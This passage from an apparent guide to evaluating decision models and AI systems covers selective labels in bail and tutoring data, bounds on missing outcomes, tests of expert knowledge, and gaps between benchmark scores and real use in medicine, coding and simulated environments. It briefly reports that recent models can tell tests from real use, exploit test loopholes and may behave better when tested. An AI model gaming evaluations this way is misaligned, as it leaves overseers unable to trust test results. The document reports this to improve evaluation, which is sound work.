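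3. Starting with the riskiest, use the model to "jail" more of them until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter group.
4. Compare the number of failures to appear with the number under the stricter judges.

No step requires guessing what a jailed person would have done, because the model only jails people whose behaviour is on record. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3% of defendants in order of predicted risk. The stricter judges had picked their additional detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of simply lowering the risk threshold for jail.

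The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision. If the model released the same share of defendants as the judges did, failures to appear would drop by about a quarter. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. This simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar files. If judges had jailed those people for good reasons that were missing from the files, the simulation overstates the gains. Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons, but the comparison of strict and lenient judges remains the stronger evidence.

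Judges may also have goals that the model lacks, a problem called omitted payoffs. This is less serious for bail than for sentencing because the law focuses bail decisions on a single risk, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who favour defendants with jobs or spouses, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A more practical objection is that no court hands its decisions to a model. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. The trial tested a simpler tool than the New York model, so it doesn't refute the simulation, but it shows how much of a potential gain can be lost in practice.

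### Putting bounds on the missing outcomes

A team that cannot recover the missing outcomes can still work out how high or low the answer could be. Statisticians call this *partial identification*.

Suppose the district's model flagged 200 pupils last year. Half got tutoring, for reasons the records don't explain. Of the 100 who didn't, 30 failed. The district wants to know what share of all 200 would have failed without tutoring, since that is how often its flags are right. The share is 15% (30 of 200) if none of the tutored pupils would have failed without tutoring and 65% (130 of 200) if all of them would have, and the records can't rule out either extreme.

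Training on untreated cases amounts to assuming that the tutored pupils would have failed at the same rate as the others, which gives 30%. But teachers probably gave places to the pupils who worried them most. Let $u$ be the failure rate among untutored pupils, $t$ the share who were tutored, and $\rho$ the ratio of the tutored pupils' risk without tutoring to the untutored pupils' risk. Then:

$$P(Y(0)=\text{fail}) = u\,\big[(1-t) + t\rho\big]$$

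With $u = 0.3$ and $t = 0.5$, a ratio between one and two gives a failure rate between 30% and 45%. For the rate to reach 50%, the district's threshold for making a pupil repeat the year, the ratio would have to be about 2.3. The staff can then discuss whether last year's teachers picked out pupils who were more than twice as likely to fail as others with the same file. If places went to the keenest pupils instead, the ratio could be below one.

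Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range without a guess about the ratio, as they did for the judges. Suppose two teachers each had 100 of the flagged pupils, assigned at random. Teacher A gave tutoring to 20, and 28 of the other 80 failed. Teacher B gave it to 80, and 2 of the other 20 failed. For Teacher A's group, the failure rate without tutoring must be between 28% and 48%, because only the 20 tutored pupils' outcomes without tutoring are unknown. For Teacher B's group, 80 are unknown, so the range is 2% to 82%. Random assignment made the two groups alike, so the narrower range applies to both.

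Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data give an exact answer instead of a range. For two decision-makers, their formula divides the difference in observed failures by the difference in observed outcomes:

$$\frac{0.28-0.02}{0.80-0.20} \approx 43\%$$

The formula also requires, roughly, that hidden facts that make the two teachers disagree more about a pupil are unrelated to that pupil's risk. A family crisis could easily break this condition if Teacher A reserves tutoring for such cases and Teacher B gives it to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong, and they provide a way to train a model using only the bounds.

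| What the district assumes | Failure rate without tutoring | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% to 65% | Can't tell |
| Tutored pupils were like the rest | 30% | No |
| Tutored pupils were one to two times as likely to fail | 30% to 45% | No |
| Chance decided which teacher each pupil had | 28% to 48% | No |
| The same, plus the condition about hidden facts | 43% | No |

Unlike the bail comparison, the teacher comparison assumes that the teachers teach equally well. A judge's decision determines whether we observe a defendant's behaviour, but Teacher B might teach better, which would lower failures among untutored pupils too. The two groups would then no longer be comparable.

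These ranges also leave out chance. With only 100 untutored pupils, the true rate behind 30 failures could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Allowing for that, ratios between one and two give a range of about 22% to 59%, and the district can no longer be sure that the rate is below 50%. More records would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty due to the unknown ratio.

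None of this helps where everyone has always made the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there is no lenient judge to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest treating a unanimous decision as if it were the missing outcome. Their method assumes that experts are right when they agree, so it could equally teach the model a prejudice they all share.

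Bounds can also help compare models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to know whether a fairer alternative to an existing algorithm would be just as accurate. When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means choosing equal shares of two groups, the regulator can check whether any pattern of missing outcomes would make the existing algorithm impossible to improve on. If none would, the paper shows how to construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. The regulator could then act without knowing what the jailed defendants would have done. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and real applications are still in preparation, so we don't yet know how often actual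 data will give such a clear answer.

### Testing whether private knowledge could explain a decision

Bounds can also identify decisions that no private knowledge would justify. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies Rambachan's test to the same bail records.

The test starts from the assumption that the judge predicts risk accurately from the file and anything else she saw in court, and that she jails everyone whose risk is above some personal threshold. Everyone she releases then has a risk below the threshold and everyone she jails has a risk above it, so the same must be true of the two groups' average risks.

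Suppose half of the defendants with bad records whom the judge released failed to appear in court. Her threshold must then be at least 50%. Suppose also that, judging by outcomes under more lenient colleagues, at most 35% of the people with good records whom she jailed would have failed to appear. Her threshold must then be at most 35%, which contradicts the first result. If she had identified the safe people among those with bad records, more of the ones she released would have appeared.

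At least 20% of the 25 judges who heard the most cases failed this test, after a correction for multiple testing. They treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The largest violations all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only the cases in the middle. A court could therefore get most of the benefit of a risk score by using it to draw attention to defendants with very high or very low predicted risk.

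The test's result depends on which facts may legitimately change a judge's threshold. Rambachan and Ludwig let the threshold vary with race and age, or with race and the seriousness of the charge, and got similar results. A judge who made allowances for unrecorded family circumstances might still fail the test without predicting badly. Passing is also weak evidence that a judge predicts well, because wide bounds make the test easy to pass.

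Replacing the failing judges with a statistical rule improved the outcome for most of the weights the researchers gave to the harm of jailing someone needlessly. For a middle range of weights, it made no difference or made the worst case worse. Proof that a person makes mistakes is therefore not enough to show that the model should decide instead.

### Whether people at the scene know better

Teams often justify keeping a person in charge by pointing out that the person has information the model doesn't. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because studies have tested different kinds of knowledge.

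A fault in the Allegheny hotline tool created an unplanned experiment. For a time after the tool was introduced, some of its inputs were wrong, often zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

Staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 71% of the cases with the highest recalculated risk, up from 58% before the tool was introduced. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

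They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake because of the fault.

Staff could still open the county's records, which held the correct information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The episode shows that experienced people can catch a wrong input when they can see the correct one. It is weaker evidence that they know useful things that appear in no record, although they may have learned some from the phone calls. Staff who see only the score, or who have never worked without it, might do much worse.

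The bail study found the opposite. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the files, and ranked defendants for release by its predictions of what the judges would do. If the judges had gained useful knowledge from seeing defendants in person, the model should have done worse than they did. It did much better. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice, whether a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their predictions worse on average.

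Averages can hide skilled individuals, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that some did better than the algorithm. They then went through case reports and collected facts that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. The explanation is tentative because there were so few judges, but it suggests that an organisation should find out whose overrides help before it gives everyone the same freedom to override.

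*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether an expert uses information that a model lacks. The test pairs cases whose model inputs are identical or nearly so. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, swapping the expert's two forecasts within a pair should make them no less accurate on average. The test makes many random swaps and checks whether the original forecasts are more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled versions.

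The district could run a simple version. Suppose it finds 20 pairs of pupils with matching files in which one pupil failed and the other passed. For each pair, a teacher had said in advance which pupil worried her more. Guessing would make her right in about 10 pairs. If she is right in 15 or more, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, she probably knows something the files don't contain. The district should collect the forecasts before it allocates places and use only pupils who were not tutored, because otherwise her warnings may change the results she is predicting.

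An expert who passes this test should not necessarily overrule the model. When Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, they found that the doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. If an expert knows a useful fact but weighs the other evidence badly, adding that fact to the model may help more than giving the expert the final say.

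Guerdan and colleagues point out that people sometimes don't know which facts a model already has, so they can't tell which of their own observations are new. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), by Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, tested whether reminders help, in an online experiment where people predicted house prices with a model's assistance. Prompts about facts unavailable to the model changed how participants combined those facts with its output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect also varied with how much participants already knew about the subject. A list of what the model can't observe is easy to provide, but a team should measure whether it helps its own staff.

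### From a suspected factor to a decision

The search for missing factors should begin by asking the people who do the work about particular cases. Experts tend to give long lists when asked in general terms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which American courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes but seemed to use only two. The district would learn more by asking each teacher about the last pupil whose prospects seemed better or worse than their grades suggested, and what changed the teacher's mind.

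To study disagreements, the district might then draw 30 pupils whom teachers rated as high-risk and the model rated as low-risk, 30 with the opposite ratings, and 30 on whom they agreed. The last group matters because a factor that is just as common there can't explain the disagreements. The interviewer should not know the model's score or the pupil's result, as in the study by Lundberg and colleagues.

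Consistent disagreement may also point to a fault in the target rather than a missing input. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) found high-risk cases in child-welfare records that hotline staff acted on but that a model trained on foster care placement did not fully capture. Some of those children may have needed help short of removal from home. Adding an input would not train the model to identify them, because its target would still be foster care placement.

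Suppose the interviews suggest that a recent upheaval at home often explains why teachers worry. Before changing the whole system, the district can record this fact for 200 randomly chosen pupils, using the same question for each, asked before the results are known. Suppose 20 of them have had an upheaval. The model's risk estimates implied that 4 of these 20 would fail, but 8 did. If the estimates were right, 8 or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time, so the factor probably adds information the model lacks. The district should also check the factor against an independent exam, as it would any new input.

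The same small sample can replace the guess about the ratio $\rho$. Imagine that 40% of last year's tutored pupils had been through an upheaval, compared with 10% of the untutored ones, and that it triples a pupil's risk. The tutored pupils' risk without tutoring would then be higher by a factor of:

$$\rho = \frac{0.4\times 3 + 0.6}{0.1\times 3 + 0.9} = 1.5$$

That puts the failure rate without tutoring at 37.5% for the 200 flagged pupils. Teachers may have acted on other facts the system could not observe, so the district should keep a range around this figure. It should estimate the threefold effect of an upheaval from untutored pupils, since tutoring may have reduced that effect on the others.

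The district should add the input if staff can collect it for every pupil in time for the decision, and if families accept the intrusion. Many parents would rather keep separations and illness private, and some will give false answers if a school asks about them.

If the district can't collect the fact for everyone, it can restrict the model to uses that are justified across the whole range. Even the lowest estimate for the flagged pupils, 15%, is well above the 5% threshold for an optional offer of help. But once the district allows for chance, its range of 22% to 59% spans the 50% threshold for repeating the year. The district can therefore use the flags to decide who is offered help, but not who repeats the year.

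If the range includes the threshold for every proposed use, and nobody can narrow the range by recording the missing factor or allocating some places by lottery, the district should drop the model, as the coeliac disease team did.

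## Checking language models and agents against the work they will do

The district's risk model does one task, so the district can test it on that task. A language model might draft a letter, suggest a diagnosis or repair software, and its developer can't test every task buyers will give it. Developers instead report results on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. For a general-purpose system, the recorded outcome $Y$ is whether the answer passes the benchmark's check, and $Y^*$ is whether someone can use the result. The unobserved factors are often ordinary facts that a user or an organisation knows but nobody tells the model.

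The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. According to the report, such testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

It is less clear how often a good score leads to a disappointing system. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap systematic, citing cases from education, software, healthcare and law. But they picked cases that show a gap, so their collection can't show how often one occurs. They also give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Several cases, including the first Epic sepsis model and the care-management algorithm, don't involve generative AI, which is the paper's subject. Another is an inference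 from older memory research that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken retention. The figures for DevAssist, a coding assistant that seems to help senior engineers and harm junior ones, come from an invented example. The paper's argument against relying on better benchmarks is stronger than its case list. A harder test of cost prediction still doesn't measure health, and a test taken with an assistant's help doesn't show what the person can do without it.

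### What current models can do

Current models are very capable when someone has clearly defined the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR (2026) reports that the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success, which is a formulation error.

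Results inside companies are uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models (inference). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with projections from benchmarks, using the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are Naam's reconstruction and compare different sets of tasks, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, a large difference is plausible, because benchmark tasks tend to come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them.

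Models also do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do with a model's help compared with what the model can do itself. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or from whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a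 search engine or a trusted website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model did better at naming conditions than people with one (their odds of success were 1.76 times as high) and about as well at choosing care.

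The conversations help to explain the gap of about 60 percentage points between the models' 94.9% and the users' 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, which accounts for roughly 26 of those points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models sometimes made mistakes too. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

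The remaining 34 points were lost after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

A medical exam would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

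The models date from 2024, and the participants read about an illness rather than having one. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and ask better questions. Bean and colleagues leave open whether users would benefit, and their results give reason to doubt it, since many users would have failed at the final step even if the model had always mentioned the right condition.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO asks the questions itself. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published that month in *Science*, in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. It reports that the system also did better on more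 typical emergency cases, by 80% to 47%.

This is strong evidence that the system is better than generalists at choosing what to ask and reaching a diagnosis. But a simulated case contains only what its writers included or what the simulator makes up. Real patients forget when their pain began, hide how much they drink, or can't afford a scan. A doctor in the room may also notice that a patient looks frightened or very ill. The study doesn't measure whether patients would follow the system's advice or recover sooner.

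A deployment in Kenya did help, by fitting the model into clinicians' existing work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

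GPT-4o was also one of the models in the British study, so the underlying model can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. At Penda, a trained person collected the facts, the tool read them without needing a good question, and someone able to judge its suggestions decided whether to use them. Penda also had to actively encourage clinicians to use the tool. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

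The Penda result has limits too. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. Reviewers worked from clinical notes, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, co-wrote the study.

### Code that passes its tests

Comparing an automated check with a user's verdict is easier in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and a solution passes if its code passes a set of tests. But an open-source project accepts a proposed change only if a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the code, reads and approves it.

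In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know which changes were written by AI.

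Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection does not always mean that the code is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After the adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points before it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests didn't cover the whole task. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some of those standards may be unwritten habits shared by maintainers, in which case they weren't available to the model.

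An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The newer study is more convincing because real maintainers made the decisions. However, its changes were smaller, averaging 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

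The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and as of mid-November 2026 METR's *Notes* listed no repeat with later models, so the figure of one half can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### How much of the gap greater capability closes

A better model makes fewer mistakes with the information it has. In METR's maintainer study, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than its predecessor, but many of its additional passes were still of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. Maintainer acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release. The study can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

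People using better models also work faster. In a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. Participants had only the running time to improve, so the pilot shows what a more capable model adds when the goal is already clear.

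Comparing work done with AI to work done without it has become harder. METR's earlier trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up's results were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the tools look less useful than they are.

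More capability helps less when a model lacks a necessary fact. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo by chat. It had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it produced two. Its own decisions caused most of the shortfall. For example, it bought one of a shop's five stands and never managed to get another. It also struggled to learn about the city from a distance. Its 60 or so calls and emails produced no usable quote, partly because of faults in its tools, and every fact it could act on came from the workers' own calls and visits.

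Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts and ran it with and without a one-page note from a "previous project manager". The note listed where to buy parts and who could wire them.

| Model | Lamps without the note | Lamps with the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Local knowledge explains only part of Sol's improvement, because the note also warned against mistakes that Sol had made in earlier versions. Each of Sol's averages comes from only five trials, but Opus had 15 trials of each kind, and its average still doubled. Both models are recent, and for both, adding the page-long note made a bigger difference than switching to the other model without the note.

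A more capable agent can get some of the information it lacks by asking, searching or testing a guess. It will recover facts that someone can tell it or that appear somewhere it is allowed to look, but not a habit that no one thinks to mention. A check that ignores missing information also gives developers no reason to train the model to ask for it.

### Simulated users and environments

Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so developers often have one model play the user while another does the work. Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. For naming conditions,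 the simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

Simulation errors can raise or lower an agent's score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a test by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents looked better with simulated customers than with real ones on moderately difficult retail tasks, but worse on hard tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team therefore can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

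Simulated *environments* have similar problems. In an early version of the lamp task, an agent met its target by taping light strips inside cardboard tubes, an untested design that worked every time in the simulation. In another trial, the simulator generated workers who could not find the delivery address, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. When Ahmed and Khalil left the workers' mistakes to the simulator, it produced only late reports and short detours. They then drew the mistakes at random, at rates close to those they had counted in Cairo, and required the simulator to follow a file of facts about the shops.

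They also adapt a known result on how far small errors in a simulator can shift a score:

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}\right| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t} E[\varepsilon_t]$$

$J$ is an agent's average score in each setting, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. At each step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event that could come next, averaged over the situations this agent would reach in reality. If the highest score is 10 lamps and the simulator is off by one percentage point at each of 50 steps, the simulated average could, in the worst case, be wrong by up to five lamps. Ahmed and Khalil have not measured the error at each step, but the example shows why long tasks need more accurate simulators. The averaging in $\varepsilon_t$ shows why accuracy matters most in the situations the agent reaches.

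A model may also detect that a test setting is artificial. In a study listed among METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because something in the test looked fake. An agent that detects a test may behave better in it than it would at work.

Simulation is still useful for finding faults cheaply, since an agent that fails with a patient and articulate simulated user will probably fail with a real one. If the agent succeeds in simulation, the team still needs to confirm the result with real people. A team can begin by running the same 30 or so requests with real and simulated users. If the agent doesn't struggle with the same requests in both tests, the team shouldn't use the simulator to choose between systems.

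### Comparing the check with the users' verdict

The team first writes down where people will use the system and what result they want. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for this. The team interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it, and collects documents about how the work is done. It then turns their concerns into things it can observe and records these in a "Context Brief", along with the constraints, the decisions to be made and what remains uncertain.

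Holmes and colleagues illustrate the brief with a rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. A manager asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a measurable question about productivity. The brief also describes how the ranking could affect a hire. For instance, busy staff may read only the applications at the top, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Holmes and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that write such a brief make better decisions, but writing one takes little effort, and without it the team has no agreed standard for judging an output.

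Suppose the district wants a language model to draft a first-month plan for each of its 100 tutored pupils. It wants plans that tutors would follow, with less time spent writing them. Another model automatically scores each plan against a checklist, based on whether the plan covers the right topics, sets weekly goals and uses the pupil's test scores.

The team should collect real requests as tutors send them. If a tutor writes "plan for Sam, struggling with fractions", the model should get those words and whatever files it would have in practice. Tidying up the request would add information that the model won't have once it is deployed. The people who will use the plans should then judge them without seeing the checklist score. As METR did, the team should mix in some plans written by people to measure how strict the judges are. Two tutors should judge some of the same plans independently,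 because if tutors can't agree on a verdict, it is a poor standard for testing the checklist.

Say 70 of the 100 plans pass the checklist, and tutors would use half of those. They would use none of the 30 that fail. The share of usable plans is then:

$$P(\text{usable}) = 0.7\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 0 = 35\%$$

With 100 plans, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 45%, but it is very unlikely to be near 70%.

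The difference affects the budget. Suppose a tutor takes 40 minutes to write a plan and 10 minutes to judge a draft, and reads only the drafts that pass.

| | If all 70 passing plans were usable | With 35 usable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judging 70 drafts | 700 minutes | 700 minutes |
| Writing the remaining plans by hand | 1,200 minutes | 2,600 minutes |
| Total | 1,900 minutes | 3,300 minutes |
| Saved, compared with writing all 100 | 2,100 minutes | 700 minutes |

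The district would save a third of the time that the checklist promised. If judging a draft took 20 minutes, it would save nothing.

The 35 plans that passed but were unusable show what to fix. Tutors might say that 20 ignored something they knew and the file didn't contain, such as that the pupil had covered fractions last month or has to leave early on Tuesdays. Another 10 might meet every item on the checklist but teach the pupil little, so the checklist is measuring the wrong thing. The last 5 might misuse information that was in the file. To test these explanations, the team can rerun the same requests with a stronger model, with a short note from the tutor, and with both. The results might look like this:

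| | Pass the checklist | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, file only | 70 | 35 |
| Stronger model, file only | 88 | 43 |
| Current model, file and tutor's note | 71 | 52 |
| Stronger model, file and tutor's note | 89 | 72 |

If the district relied on the checklist, it would pay for the stronger model and drop the note. But tutors gain twice as much from the note as from the stronger model, and they gain the most from having both. Because each version answers the same requests, the team can count how many verdicts change between versions. If the stronger model made 12 plans usable and 4 unusable, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the team should try more requests before paying for the model.

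Tutors' approval is also a stand-in, since the district wants pupils to learn. A tutor may like a plan because it is easy to follow, much as users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest also measuring what people can do later without the system. They define usefulness as a person's ability after using a system minus a reference level, which can be the same person's ability beforehand. But tutors may also improve through ordinary practice during the term, and a before-and-after comparison would count that improvement as the system's effect. To account for this, the district could ask tutors to write a few plans unaided after a term with the model, and compare those plans with ones by tutors who never had it.

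The district can still use the checklist to discard drafts before a tutor reads them, because in this example a plan that fails is reliably unusable. But a plan that passes is no more likely to be usable than not, so the district should not send it to a pupil just because it passed. Whenever the model, the checklist or the kind of request changes, tutors should judge a new sample of plans, including a few that failed.

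## Testing in the place of use before the system acts

The tutors who judged the model's plans had not yet given one to a pupil. To find out what happens when they do, a team needs a live test, which it can run in four stages, each giving the system more influence over people. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. In a *supervised pilot*, staff see the output, and a qualified person checks it before it takes effect. In a *randomised trial*, the team randomly selects which cases, staff or schools get the output. In a *staged release*, the organisation extends the system in steps and reviews the results before each one.

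| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Main cost | Stop the project if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing or late inputs, a changed population, accuracy on new cases | How people react to the output | A live data connection, and waiting for outcomes | Performance stays below the required level after repairs |
| Supervised pilot | Extra work, ignored advice, common harms | Whether results beat the old process; rare harms | A reviewer for every case | Reviewers miss serious errors, or a protected measure passes its limit |
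| Randomised trial | Whether the output improves decisions and results | Rare harms; effects in very different places | Many cases, some of them without the system | It finds harm, or rules out a gain worth the cost |
| Staged release | Rarer harms, and problems of scale | The cause of a change, if everyone has the system | Monitoring, and slower benefits | Harm exceeds the agreed rate |

The number of stages a system needs depends on how much harm an error could do. For optional offers of help, the district might need only a silent trial, a short pilot and a gradual release, but a model that decided who repeats the year would need all four stages.

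### A silent trial that found a fault

Infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys, often have repeated ultrasound scans for several years, and some have invasive tests. The swelling goes away by itself in many infants. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict from the scans which infants will need surgery. On past scans, its AUC was 0.90.

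From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients while the clinic's doctors worked as usual without seeing its predictions. On 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the AUC was only 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed, so the team added age and side to the model, but the AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files, while the new scans were PNG files. When the team converted the new scans to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

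The team had used those scans to find the fault, so it needed new ones to test the repair. It retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The version using images alone had an AUC of 0.92. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery and nearly half of those that didn't, so only about one flag in five was correct. That may be accurate enough to decide which children to watch closely, but not which to operate on.

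Doctors would soon have noticed a tool that flagged everyone. If the fault had affected only one clinic's files, they might have missed it, and a silent trial that stored every prediction would have been much more likely to reveal it.

A silent trial also keeps the predictions from changing the outcomes, so they cannot become self-fulfilling the way they did in the radiotherapy example. But the trial uses the same target variable as earlier tests. In Toronto, the target was whether surgeons operated, so the model could have scored well by reproducing any mistakes in their judgement. The trial also could not show whether doctors would order fewer tests if they saw the predictions. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent deployment in a laboratory cannot directly establish that a tool reduces pathologists' workload.

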